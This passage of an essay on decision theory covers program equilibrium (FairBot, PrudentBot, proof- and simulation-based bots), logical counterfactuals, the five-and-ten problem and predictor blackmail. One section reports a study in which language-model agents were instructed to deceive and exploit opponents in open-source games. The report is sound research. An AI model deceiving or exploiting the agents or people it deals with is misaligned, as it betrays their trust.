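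If everything PA proves is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation is consistent with this rule, and mutual defection seems to be as well.

The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

*If PA proves "□P → P", then PA proves P.*

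The arrow means "if … then", so "□P → P" means that if PA can prove P, then P is true. Löb's theorem implies that PA can prove this only for statements P that it also proves outright, even though one might expect PA to prove it for every P. For example, let P be "0 = 1". Then "□P → P" amounts to saying that PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. If PA could prove this, it would also prove that 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is a famous result of Kurt Gödel's.

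The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If PA proves L, it also proves "if L is provable, then P". PA can verify the proof of L, so it also proves that L is provable, and therefore proves P. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable". If PA also proves "if P is provable, then P", it can conclude "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. PA therefore proves L and, by the same reasoning as before, proves P.

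Now let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. PA proves each line of the following argument:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B | FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does |
| 2 | □B → A | FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 does |
| 3 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Lines 1 and 2 |
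| 4 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of "A and B" can be turned into a proof of each part |
| 5 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 4 and 3 |
| 6 | A and B | Löb's theorem, applied to line 5 |

So PA proves that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds a proof of this and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show this. There is no matching argument for joint defection, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

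The six lines don't require the two programs to have the same text. One could be in Python and the other in a different language. Barasz and colleagues note that the FairBots can even look for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything the argument needs.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. This wastes $1,000, since CooperateBot would have cooperated even if FairBot had defected. An FDT agent would defect against CooperateBot.

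A program that always cooperates isn't necessarily the sort of thing to which one owes cooperation in return. Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly example, in which someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could have mutated into a form that would put her in hospital and have a small chance of causing a wider outbreak, but it didn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus has cooperated, yet nobody thinks she owes it the chance to spread.

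They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot would cooperate if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot has to rule out such a proof. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

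FairBot and PrudentBot both pass the DefectBot test, so when either of them meets PrudentBot, each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does. The earlier argument from Löb's theorem then shows that both cooperate. CooperateBot fails the test, so PrudentBot defects against it. The table gives the moves and the payoff to the author of the program on the left.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
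|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Both cooperate: $1,000,000 | Both cooperate: $1,000,000 | Both cooperate: $1,000,000 | Both defect: $1,000 |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate: $1,000,000 | Both cooperate: $1,000,000 | Only CooperateBot cooperates: $1,001,000 | Both defect: $1,000 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. If it checked only how the opponent treats PrudentBot, it could not tell FairBot from CooperateBot, since PA proves that each of them cooperates with it. Barasz and colleagues prove that no program of this proof-based kind can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot without considering a third program.

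PrudentBot does well in this table, but no program does best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They think such opponents would rarely arise naturally and that PrudentBot does well enough against the opponents that would, but had no formal way to state this.

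### Proofs of limited length

FairBot, as defined above, searches infinitely many possible proofs for one showing that its opponent cooperates, and defects if there is none. No real computer can finish such a search, so a practical version can check only proofs of at most *k* symbols, and defects if it doesn't find one. Duclaux and colleagues call this program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

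Two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch proved and which appeared in a journal in 2019. It might seem that the bots would always defect, because each would need to prove that the other can prove that the first can prove something, and so on, and no proof of limited length could contain all of this. Löb's theorem avoids that regress.

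Nobody knows how large that threshold is. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a collection of problems for mathematicians, lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, along with the question of whether it grows only polynomially with the length of the programs, which would keep it from growing exponentially. Even a modest threshold could be impractical, because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols, far too many to try one by one.

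CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots with a large enough *k* defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds friendlier than DupocBot. The proof that two DupocBots cooperate still works with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout.

The same swap settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open in 2022. Duclaux and colleagues set up a proof system that treats the two words symmetrically, so that swapping them turns any valid proof into another of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it is the one that defects. The result holds for every *k*, and Duclaux and colleagues checked it in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical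 proofs.

### Simulating the opponent

A program could avoid proofs altogether by running its opponent to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and they never finish. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a small amount of chance:

*With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on my own code and copy its move.*

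Here ε is a small number, such as 1%. When two of these programs meet, the first will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. But at every level the program has a 1% chance of cooperating outright instead of starting another simulation. The chance of going more than 1,000 levels deep is 0.99¹⁰⁰¹, or about 0.004%, and the chance of never stopping is zero. On average, the chain has 99 simulations. The last one cooperates and each level above copies it, so both programs always cooperate.

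However, a defector can occasionally exploit the program. With ε at 1%, DefectBot's author gets 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 on average. A two-boxer expects the same amount from Newcomb's predictor, since the program in effect predicts DefectBot with 99% accuracy. An author who instead submits another copy of Oesterheld's program gets $1,000,000, so two copies form a program equilibrium.

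Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the one-shot game, the simulation takes the place of the previous round. Oesterheld shows how to convert other strategies for repeated two-player games in the same way.

With three players, the method can fail to halt. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. For small ε this is almost two, so the number of simulations can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the approach to more players and shows that simulation can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem unless the programs have access to the same random numbers. Still, simulation is easier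 to put into practice than proof search, and it works on programs whose code is hard to interpret.

### Searching for both answers at once

A different proposal keeps the proofs but changes how the search ends. In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (November 2026), LessWrong user transhumanist_atom_understander objected to FairBot's rule of defecting whenever it fails to find a proof. Anyone running FairBot has to choose an arbitrary point to stop searching. Also, if PA is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including "DefectBot cooperates", so FairBot would cooperate with everyone, even DefectBot.

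The proposed program instead searches the proofs in order for either "I should cooperate" or "I should defect", and acts on whichever it finds first. If PA were inconsistent, the program's move would depend on the order of the search and would not automatically be "cooperate".

The difficulty is choosing the two statements. The first attempt failed because the program either cooperated or ran forever. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) reports a better pair. The program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent's cooperation is provable, and defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's defection is proved before its own. It cooperates with itself and with CooperateBot, and defects against DefectBot.

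This reproduces FairBot's results, including the wasted $1,000 against CooperateBot, and removes the arbitrary stopping point. But the author found the two statements by using a computer to try many combinations, and says there is no rationale for them yet. Without one, it is hard to know what the corresponding statements would be in other games.

### Does any of this depend on logical decision theory?

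These theorems are about programs, and none assumes a decision theory. A CDT agent who expects her opponent to submit FairBot can submit FairBot too. Her submission *causes* the other program to find a proof and cooperate, which earns her $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 she would get with DefectBot. In MacDermott and colleagues' terms, she chooses a rule instead of an act, and ordinary physical causation is enough to justify her choice because the other program reads her rule.

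The twin prisoner's dilemma is different because the twin does not read anything. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always replace their programs with ones that look the same to their opponents but make whatever move they like. They prove that the only stable outcomes, leaving aside random choices of program, are then those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both players defect. An LDT agent would still cooperate with her twin under these conditions, because she doesn't think she could make the switch without her twin making it too. So program equilibrium doesn't support LDT in the case where LDT and CDT disagree.

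It does help LDT in other ways. FairBot is an exact example of two players cooperating when each one's choice depends on a forecast of the other's, so the circularity one might suspect in superrational cooperation need not prevent it. FairBot also shows that players can recognise a suitable partner without being copies of each other. It works without an answer to MacAskill's question of what makes two physical processes the same algorithm, because it only has to prove what its opponent will do.

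FairBot applies a fixed rule that ignores the payoffs, so it would behave the same way if cooperating were worth nothing. It is therefore not an LDT agent, which compares what would follow from each of its possible outputs. A program that tried to make this comparison by proof could find spurious proofs about its own action, which make a good option look bad only because the program won't take it.

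Barasz and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky, ask whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". Perfect exchange of source code is artificial, and the proof searches might take impossibly long. The researchers claim only to have shown that a better approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.

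### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

People have had trouble getting programs to analyse one another in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 open tournament in which the programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse the code went so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored it and played at random. Language models can read code that isn't in a form suited to formal proof, though they can misread it.

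Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten consecutive rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the names of the strategies. It still scored 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not relying on labels such as "TitForTat". These are good scores, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. But the question was much easier than FairBot's, because the opponent always cooperated and did not read any code.

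In a second experiment, agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 *wrote* the programs. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten matches of ten rounds. In every round, each agent could study its opponent's previous program before submitting a new one in Python, and the two new programs then played ten moves of the prisoner's dilemma.

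The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only moderate amounts to other types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. It could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

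These results are weak evidence about program equilibrium, because the programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round and soon stopped reading it. After that round, the agents mostly submitted simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's earlier moves. With ten moves to play, a program can reward cooperation and punish defection without looking at any code, so a one-shot game would be a better test.

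Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used one-shot games, but none that tempted players to defect. They had o4-mini repeatedly rewrite one player's program in response to the other's. In three games where both players always receive the same payoff, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, performance was unstable and fell in the later stages. o4-mini read the opponent's code while writing each program, but the finished programs did not read any code.

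In Glass, players submit strategies in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. Before deciding, the dictator sees the other player's strategy. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and works out what the dictator's strategy implies. Payoffs rise with the logarithm of the amount received, so the other player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as the dictator loses by giving one.

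Glass entered nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge all 81 pairings, including each strategy against itself. Mirror, which shares only with strategies that would share with it, came first with 59.06 points. A strategy that also punishes unconditional generosity was just behind with 59.01. Generous, which always shares, came eighth with 48.08, and Selfish, which never shares, came last with 40.43. The ranking depends on which strategies Glass entered, but the decisions varied little between models. GPT-5.6 Sol matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 matched it on 78.

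Glass argues that this setting rewards functional decision theory over causal decision theory (CDT), because Mirror beats Selfish even though taking pays the dictator more in any single encounter. The argument holds for an agent who applies CDT to each encounter separately. But the players here choose a document, and a CDT agent can see that submitting Mirror causes other dictators to share with her, so she would submit it too, just as she would submit FairBot.

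When Mirror meets Mirror, each shares if the other would, so both could share or both could take. FairBot has the same problem, but its rule about proofs settles the outcome, and Mirror has no such rule. The language model judged that both would share. Glass notes that this result comes from the model rather than the strategy, so two Mirrors could take from each other if a different model judged the game.

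## Is there a fact about what would follow if a fixed function had a different output?

To compare her options, an LDT agent has to suppose, for each one, that her decision procedure returns it, and all but one of these suppositions are false.

A *logical counterfactual* is a statement about what would be so if a fixed computation had an output it does not have. Philosophers call such statements *counterpossibles*, because the "if" part is impossible. Jessica Taylor, a critic of logical counterfactuals, gives an example in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. She asks you to imagine finding out that you are a robot with source code A. You took action X, though you believed at the time that you could have taken Y. Later you run A on the observations you had then, and it returns X. What would have happened if you had taken Y? If your code had still been A, then A would have had to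 return Y for an input on which it returns X. The claim that A returns Y for that input is false in the same way that 6288 + 1048 = 3159 is false.

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, a result called the principle of explosion. Suppose an agent's function returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, and she assumes that it doesn't. Since it does return "one box", either it returns "one box" or box B contains a tiger. But she has assumed that it doesn't return "one box", so box B contains a tiger. She could derive any other statement in the same way.

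The standard account of counterfactuals does not help an FDT agent. On that account, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B is so in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is so. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the statement counts as true by default. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and so presumably could not have been fish. "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be different" and "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is" seem to conflict, but on the standard account both are true. Likewise, the agent would find that if her function returned "both boxes" she would get $1,000, and also that she would get $1,001,000, so she could not use these statements to compare her options.

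Yet people do reason about impossible suppositions, and some of their conclusions seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, mention the open question of whether P = NP, or roughly, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. We can describe how the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP, and the description would still seem right if someone proved that P ≠ NP. FDT needs a theory that explains what makes such a description right.

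### Taking $5 over $10

The *five-and-ten problem* shows what can go wrong without such a theory. A program must take either $5 or $10. It knows its own code and how the payment works, and it searches, up to some limit, for proofs in PA of statements of this form:

*If I take the $5, I get $x, and if I take the $10, I get $y.*

If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, since the $10 pays more. But let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

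1. Suppose PA proves S. Then the program finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because taking the $5 pays $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
4. So if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can formalise this reasoning, so it proves "if S is provable, then S".
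5. By Löb's theorem, which made two FairBots cooperate, PA proves S.

If the search runs long enough to find this proof, the program takes the $5. It has made no mathematical error, because S is true. The program rejects the $10 because it looks worthless, but it looks that way only because the program rejects it.

The mistake is in the program's design, which uses the "if … then" of logic to express what *would* happen. The program could avoid the false "if" part by occasionally acting at random, so that each action has some probability, and then conditioning on the action. But it would then evaluate the rarer action based on the unusual circumstances in which that action occurs. This is why the EDT agent in the cosmic ray problem left a $100 bill behind.

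### Searching from the best outcome down

An agent that uses a different kind of proof search takes the $10. In *proof-based UDT*, which Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it checks for each action whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome", and it takes the first action for which there is a proof. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes the first action on its list of actions.

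This agent, choosing between $5 and $10, first looks for a way to get $10, and PA easily proves that taking the $10 pays $10. If PA could prove that the agent does not take the $5, it could also prove, spuriously, that taking the $5 pays $10. But then the agent would find the spurious proof and take the $5, so PA would have proved something false. This can't happen if PA proves only true statements.

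Soares and Fallenstein credit the general argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. If PA could prove that the agent won't take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent would then take either that action, contradicting the first proof, or another action that really leads to the best outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA can't rule out any of the agent's actions in advance and the spurious proofs never arise.

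Proof-based UDT also cooperates with its twin. It first searches for a proof that some move gets it $1,001,000, the payoff for defecting alone, and finds none, because the twin makes the same move. It then searches for a proof that some move gets it $1,000,000, and finds one for cooperating. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because a proof about the whole situation takes account of them, even if one is written in another programming language.

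The method defines a good choice but is not a practical program, because the agent would have to know when no proof exists, and no program can determine that in general. It also requires actions to have definite, provable outcomes, which excludes most situations involving chance and may exclude those where other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

The method can go wrong even in simple cases if the agent uses it to evaluate a program other than itself. Suppose that "High", "Med" and "Low" lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and that some program always returns "Low". PA proves that this program never returns "Med", so it also proves that if the program returned "Med", the outcome would be worth 3. If the search checks "Med" before "High", it picks "Med" as the program's best option. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an extended version of the same work, Soares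 and Fallenstein (2015) ask, "Is a rock with the word 'Low' written on it an agent?", and wonder whether it even makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program chose "High".

So the method works for the agent's own choice because PA can't prove in advance what the agent will do. We can't use the method to work out what would follow if a program whose output we already know had returned something else.

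### Which facts change with the output?

The other approach that Soares and Fallenstein consider is the graph, which FDT also uses. Even if the agent could recognise her procedure wherever it runs, she would still need a rule for how setting its output affects other algorithms. Suppose an opponent does what she does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Clearly, his move should change with her output, and a separate node should represent chance. But other people may base their decisions on a rough picture of how she behaves, without referring directly to her procedure. It is unclear how much their decisions should change with her output.

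A more detailed version of the graph approach starts with what the *do* operation should mean for logical facts. In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an agent's act is in her future, so she can't have observed it yet. In a graph that includes logical facts, she may already have observed some of it. For Parfit's hitchhiker at the cash machine, an arrow runs from "my procedure pays", the output she is choosing, to the driver's forecast, and from there to "I am in the city", which she has already observed.

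If she sets the output to "keep the money" and holds on to everything she has observed, she is still in the city and $1,000 richer. If she sets the output and *forgets* the facts downstream of it, she has to work out again where she would be, and the driver has probably left her in the desert. She must also decide whether to cut the arrows that lead *into* her output, as Pearl's operation does. Together these choices give four possible operators:

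| | Remembers downstream facts | Forgets downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts incoming arrows | CDT with logical causes: keeps the money | The *logical do-operator* that FDT needs: pays |
| Leaves incoming arrows | EDT: keeps the money | EDT that undoes some of its updating: pays |

She pays without a prior commitment only in the right-hand column. The choice between the rows matters when something influenced her procedure's output. If a lesion affected her reasoning itself, she would treat her output as evidence about the lesion if she left the incoming arrows in place, but not if she cut them.

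Even if she forgets downstream facts, she still refuses to pay in some cases where UDT would pay. When Omega bets on a digit of π, for example, the digit is not downstream of her choice, so she still knows it is even and refuses. She would pay only if she were also logically updateless.

The operator requires an account of what makes one logical fact downstream of another. One option is *conditional independence*, which statisticians use to infer causal graphs from data. Suppose you haven't worked out the sum that the two calculators are computing, 6288 + 1048. If you learn that one display shows an even number, you will expect the other to show one too. But once you know that the sum is 7336, you learn nothing more about one display by seeing that the other, working display shows it. This pattern fits a graph with arrows from the sum to each display.

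Such patterns do not always determine which way the arrows point. A graph in which A influences B and B influences C produces the same pattern as one in which B influences both A and C. But setting B would change only C in the first graph, and both A and C in the second. A defender can hope that real graphs contain enough other facts to settle the direction.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent who already knows all the facts sees no correlations between them, because each has probability one. She could return to an earlier state in which she didn't know them. She could also use a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs, and take its probabilities from an earlier step. Or she could count two facts as related when an argument for one makes it easier to write an argument for the other, which could work even for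 facts she already knows. These are all still proposals, and an agent who used one today would have to draw part of her graph by intuition.

She would also need to be careful about self-locating beliefs. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin while she sleeps and wakes her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She never remembers an earlier waking, and at each one she may bet on tails. Because she would win twice on tails, she should risk up to $2 to win $1. But if she gives tails a probability of two thirds because it involves more wakings, and also credits her choice with the winnings from both, she counts the second waking twice. She will then risk up to $4 to win $1. At $4, she gains $2 on tails and loses $4 on heads, an average loss of $1 per toss. EDT has the same problem. She can avoid it by leaving the probability of tails at one half, but that requires an arbitrary distinction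 between a calculation she does in her head and one she reads off a calculator.

### Is there anything to find?

Yudkowsky and Soares think research might supply the missing account of logical dependence. Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, thinks there is no such account to find. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026), she points out that Yudkowsky and Soares at one point describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical", but she thinks it is also philosophical.

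Her title recalls the fable in which mice agree that a bell on the cat would keep them safe, until one of them asks who will put it there. The bell corresponds to the graph of logical dependence that FDT needs, which nobody knows how to produce.

jessicata first argues that the problem must be difficult, impossible or badly posed. A defender of FDT could accept that much. Her own view is that it is badly posed: the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist, so FDT has no adequate definition. She directs this at the formula Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, and not at TDT, UDT or versions of EDT that condition on logical facts.

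To make the claim exact, she starts with a consistent mathematical theory, such as PA, that can prove the true statements about what programs return. In a *computational logical counterfactual*, we suppose, for example, that a program returns one value on some input when it actually returns another.

Under these conditions, the theory always refutes the supposition. If a program adds 6288 and 1048 and returns 7336, one can turn a record of its run into a proof that it returns 7336. Anyone who supposes without contradiction that it returns 3159 must reject some step of that proof. But each step is trivial and uses rules that appear in many other calculations, so there is no mathematical reason to reject one step and keep the others. If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, would 6289 + 1048 be 3160, or would it still be 7337? An agent who imagines her procedure returning something else faces the same kind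 of question about the predictor's calculations, and even about the arithmetic that determines her payoff.

This is a strong objection to the idea that mathematics alone settles what would follow, but it is weaker against the view that the agent's situation or purposes could help settle it.

### Two readings of "my decision procedure"

The philosopher Alexander Kocurek accepts CDT but defends FDT against this objection in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). He argues that FDT rarely needs impossible suppositions when the agent is human, and that these suppositions are manageable when FDT does need them.

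The sentence "the number of planets could have been odd" has two readings, which philosophers call *de re* and *de dicto*. The *de re* reading is about the number eight, because there are eight planets, and it is false because eight could not have been odd. The *de dicto* reading is about however many planets there might have been, and it is true because there could have been nine.

The sentence "My decision procedure returns 'both boxes'" has the same two readings. On one reading, "my decision procedure" refers to the particular function the agent uses, and if that function returns "one box", it is impossible for it to return "both boxes". On the other, the phrase refers to whichever procedure she uses. She could have used a different one, so it is possible that the procedure she used returned "both boxes".

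Kocurek thinks the de re reading matters only to an agent who is certain which function she runs and certain that she would still run it whatever it returned. Most people know far too little about how they make decisions to meet this condition. He allows exceptions, such as someone who has had a series of invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of one theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. An AI that can read its own source code may also qualify, and FDT's developers had artificial agents in mind from the start.

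Kocurek says that on the de dicto reading, FDT still recommends one-boxing, smoking and staying in Damascus. This seems right. If the agent had used a procedure that takes both boxes, a predictor who examined her would have examined that procedure and left box B empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a similar idea because a predictor forecasts the function the agent actually uses. Kocurek's reading avoids this problem when the predictor examines the agent herself, but not when she plays against her twin, a case he doesn't discuss. If she imagines having had a different procedure, her twin still has the old one and makes the same move. She could instead imagine that whoever wrote their code had written something else, but not if they got the same code independently. The de dicto reading is therefore close to having a CDT agent choose a rule rather than an act.

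An FDT agent who wants to cooperate with her twin, or who is certain of her own code, still needs counterpossibles. Kocurek lists several existing accounts of them. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by similarity to the actual world. Others extend causal graphs with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise, as FDT does. Kocurek's own approach treats a counterpossible as a shift in what its words mean. You evaluate one by finding reinterpretations that make the "if" part true and checking whether the "then" part is true under them.

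According to Kocurek, Schwarz worries that impossible suppositions will break the rules of probability. If an agent supposes "A and not A", she should give both A and "not A" a probability of one, but the two probabilities have to add up to one. Kocurek replies that this confuses the agent's "not" with the "not" of the theorist who describes her. In the theorist's sense, A has probability one and its negation has probability zero, so the sum is correct. The agent's "not A" also has probability one, but under her supposition it no longer means the negation of A.

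The reply deals with the probabilities but leaves open which reinterpretations the agent should consider. Kocurek says this depends on context and that the problem remains to that extent. The essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* similarly objects that logicians can model impossible suppositions without much trouble, but FDT doesn't specify what depends on what under them. Kocurek also suggests that an AI could learn which graphs or similarity rankings get the best results in typical situations. That might work well in practice, but in an unfamiliar situation the AI would have no independent way to check whether its graph was right.

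### Does CDT have the same problem?

Ordinary counterfactuals also cause trouble if the laws of nature are deterministic. The laws and the initial state of the universe then determine what an agent does. If she had done something else, it seems that either something would have broken a law or the initial state would have been different. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, points out that standard theories imply one or the other, although neither seems true when we hold fixed whatever her choice does not cause. Either implication is a problem for CDT. Gallow proposes a theory that avoids both, and Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, explains why he is not convinced.

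CDT's defenders therefore can't object that only FDT relies on an unsettled account of counterfactuals. But FDT's problem is worse, because the same function can't consistently return a different output for the same input. In CDT's case, philosophers are arguing about which consistent alternative to use, such as a universe with a slightly different beginning.

The difference is smaller for a deterministic program that tries to plan using a complete description of itself. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) tells a story about a robot that promises to deliver pizza by the shortest route and takes an hour. The customer sues and uses a simulation of the launch to show that another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot objects that the simulation leaves out the robot itself, and that a complete simulation could never show the other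 route, because the simulated robot would follow its programming and choose the long one.

The customer wins. Another robot explains afterwards that every delivery robot tries the complete simulation at some point, but sees only its simulated self starting a simulation, and so on until memory runs out. A robot can plan a route only with a model that leaves out its own decision-making.

A CDT agent can usually leave her decision-making out of her model, since her act enters the model at one point. But Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. A model that treats the action as a single node, without the computation behind it, may miss the danger. An LDT agent has a further difficulty, because her procedure may also run inside a predictor or a twin. She has to leave its output open everywhere it appears in her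 model, so she must know where it appears.

### What is left without a theory?

An agent dealing with exact copies of herself can know what would follow from each choice. Suppose a program describes the whole situation, including the agent and her twin. She can replace each copy of her code with an instruction to return "cooperate", run the new program and note what she gets, then do the same with "defect" and compare the results. The altered programs are different from the original, and what they do is an ordinary mathematical fact, so no function has to return something it doesn't. LDT's case for cooperating with an exact copy, or for taking one box when the predictor runs the agent's own code, may therefore not need a general theory of counterpossibles. A critic like Lewis can still deny that this is the right comparison, even though it is well defined.

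The replacement method becomes unclear when the other agent's code is equivalent to hers but written differently, or when a predictor works out her choice by a shortcut. There may then be no copy of her code to replace. Pragmatic FDT goes somewhat further by using any correspondence the agent can find and check.

Most of the argument for choosing policies also still holds. An agent can compare plans using the probabilities she held before a coin toss without supposing anything impossible, so she can still pay Omega. But to extend this to the digit of π, she would have to suppose that an even digit is odd, which is another counterpossible.

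An agent who has not yet worked out what her procedure will return could also condition on each possible answer. Soares and Fallenstein note that she can know the laws of logic and a program's code without knowing what the program returns. Each answer is therefore still possible from her point of view. But conditioning this way is a form of EDT, so she would face the objections to EDT, including any case in which her output is evidence of something it doesn't affect.

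The greatest loss would be a general rule for agents who are only partly alike, and for predictors who make their forecasts by their own methods. Soares and Fallenstein considered what to do if people can build highly capable AI before anyone has such a rule. One option is to have the AI work out which decision theory people would want if they had more time to think. But people would first have to trust the AI to make that decision well, and it would need some decision theory in the meantime. Even if people chose CDT for that, they would still have to specify which part of the physical machine counts as the AI's action.

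## Do these agents resist threats and bargain well?

A blackmailer who can predict people has little reason to threaten someone who won't pay. To take advantage of this, an LDT agent only has to know how the threat depends on whether she would give in. She doesn't need a general theory of what would change if her decision procedure had a different output.

### Blackmail by a predictor

In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent. Publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. He has written a program that, once started, notifies the agent by letter and publishes the information unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. He can't stop the program after it starts. He wants the money but not the exposure, so he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay.

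CDT and EDT agents who receive the letter both pay, because they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so he threatens them. Either agent would have paid beforehand for a way to bind herself to refuse.

An FDT agent asks what would follow from each answer her procedure could return on reading the letter. Let *e* be the probability that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for someone who pays:

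Pay: −$1,000

Refuse: −*e* × $1,000,000

If he never makes this mistake, refusing costs nothing, because the letter never comes. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so it is still the better policy. She refuses even after the letter arrives, when she knows he has misjudged her and she is about to lose $1,000,000. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so she pays.

FDT agents therefore give in to some blackmail. By this arithmetic, the agent pays any demand smaller than *e* times the damage, so a blackmailer with an error rate of 0.09% could ask for $899 and get it. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher demands $100 million from a trading program to prevent a market crash that would cost it $150 million. Refusing is the better policy there unless the researcher misjudges more than two in three refusers. Refusal works less well when the demand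 is small relative to the threatened damage.

Some blackmailers don't predict at all. If the agent is sure that her blackmailer would have threatened her whatever her policy was, she pays, just as a CDT agent would. Suppose instead that he is reckless in this way with probability *t* and otherwise predicts perfectly. Refusing then has an expected cost of *t* × $1,000,000, so she should pay if *t* is above 0.1%. As with Omega and No-mega, she has to use the probability she held before the letter came, because a refuser would get such a letter only from a reckless blackmailer.

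A calculating blackmailer might therefore try to make himself reckless. If he does this because he expects the agent to give in to reckless people, his threat still depends on her policy, so she has a reason to refuse him too. But she may be unable to tell him from someone who was always reckless.

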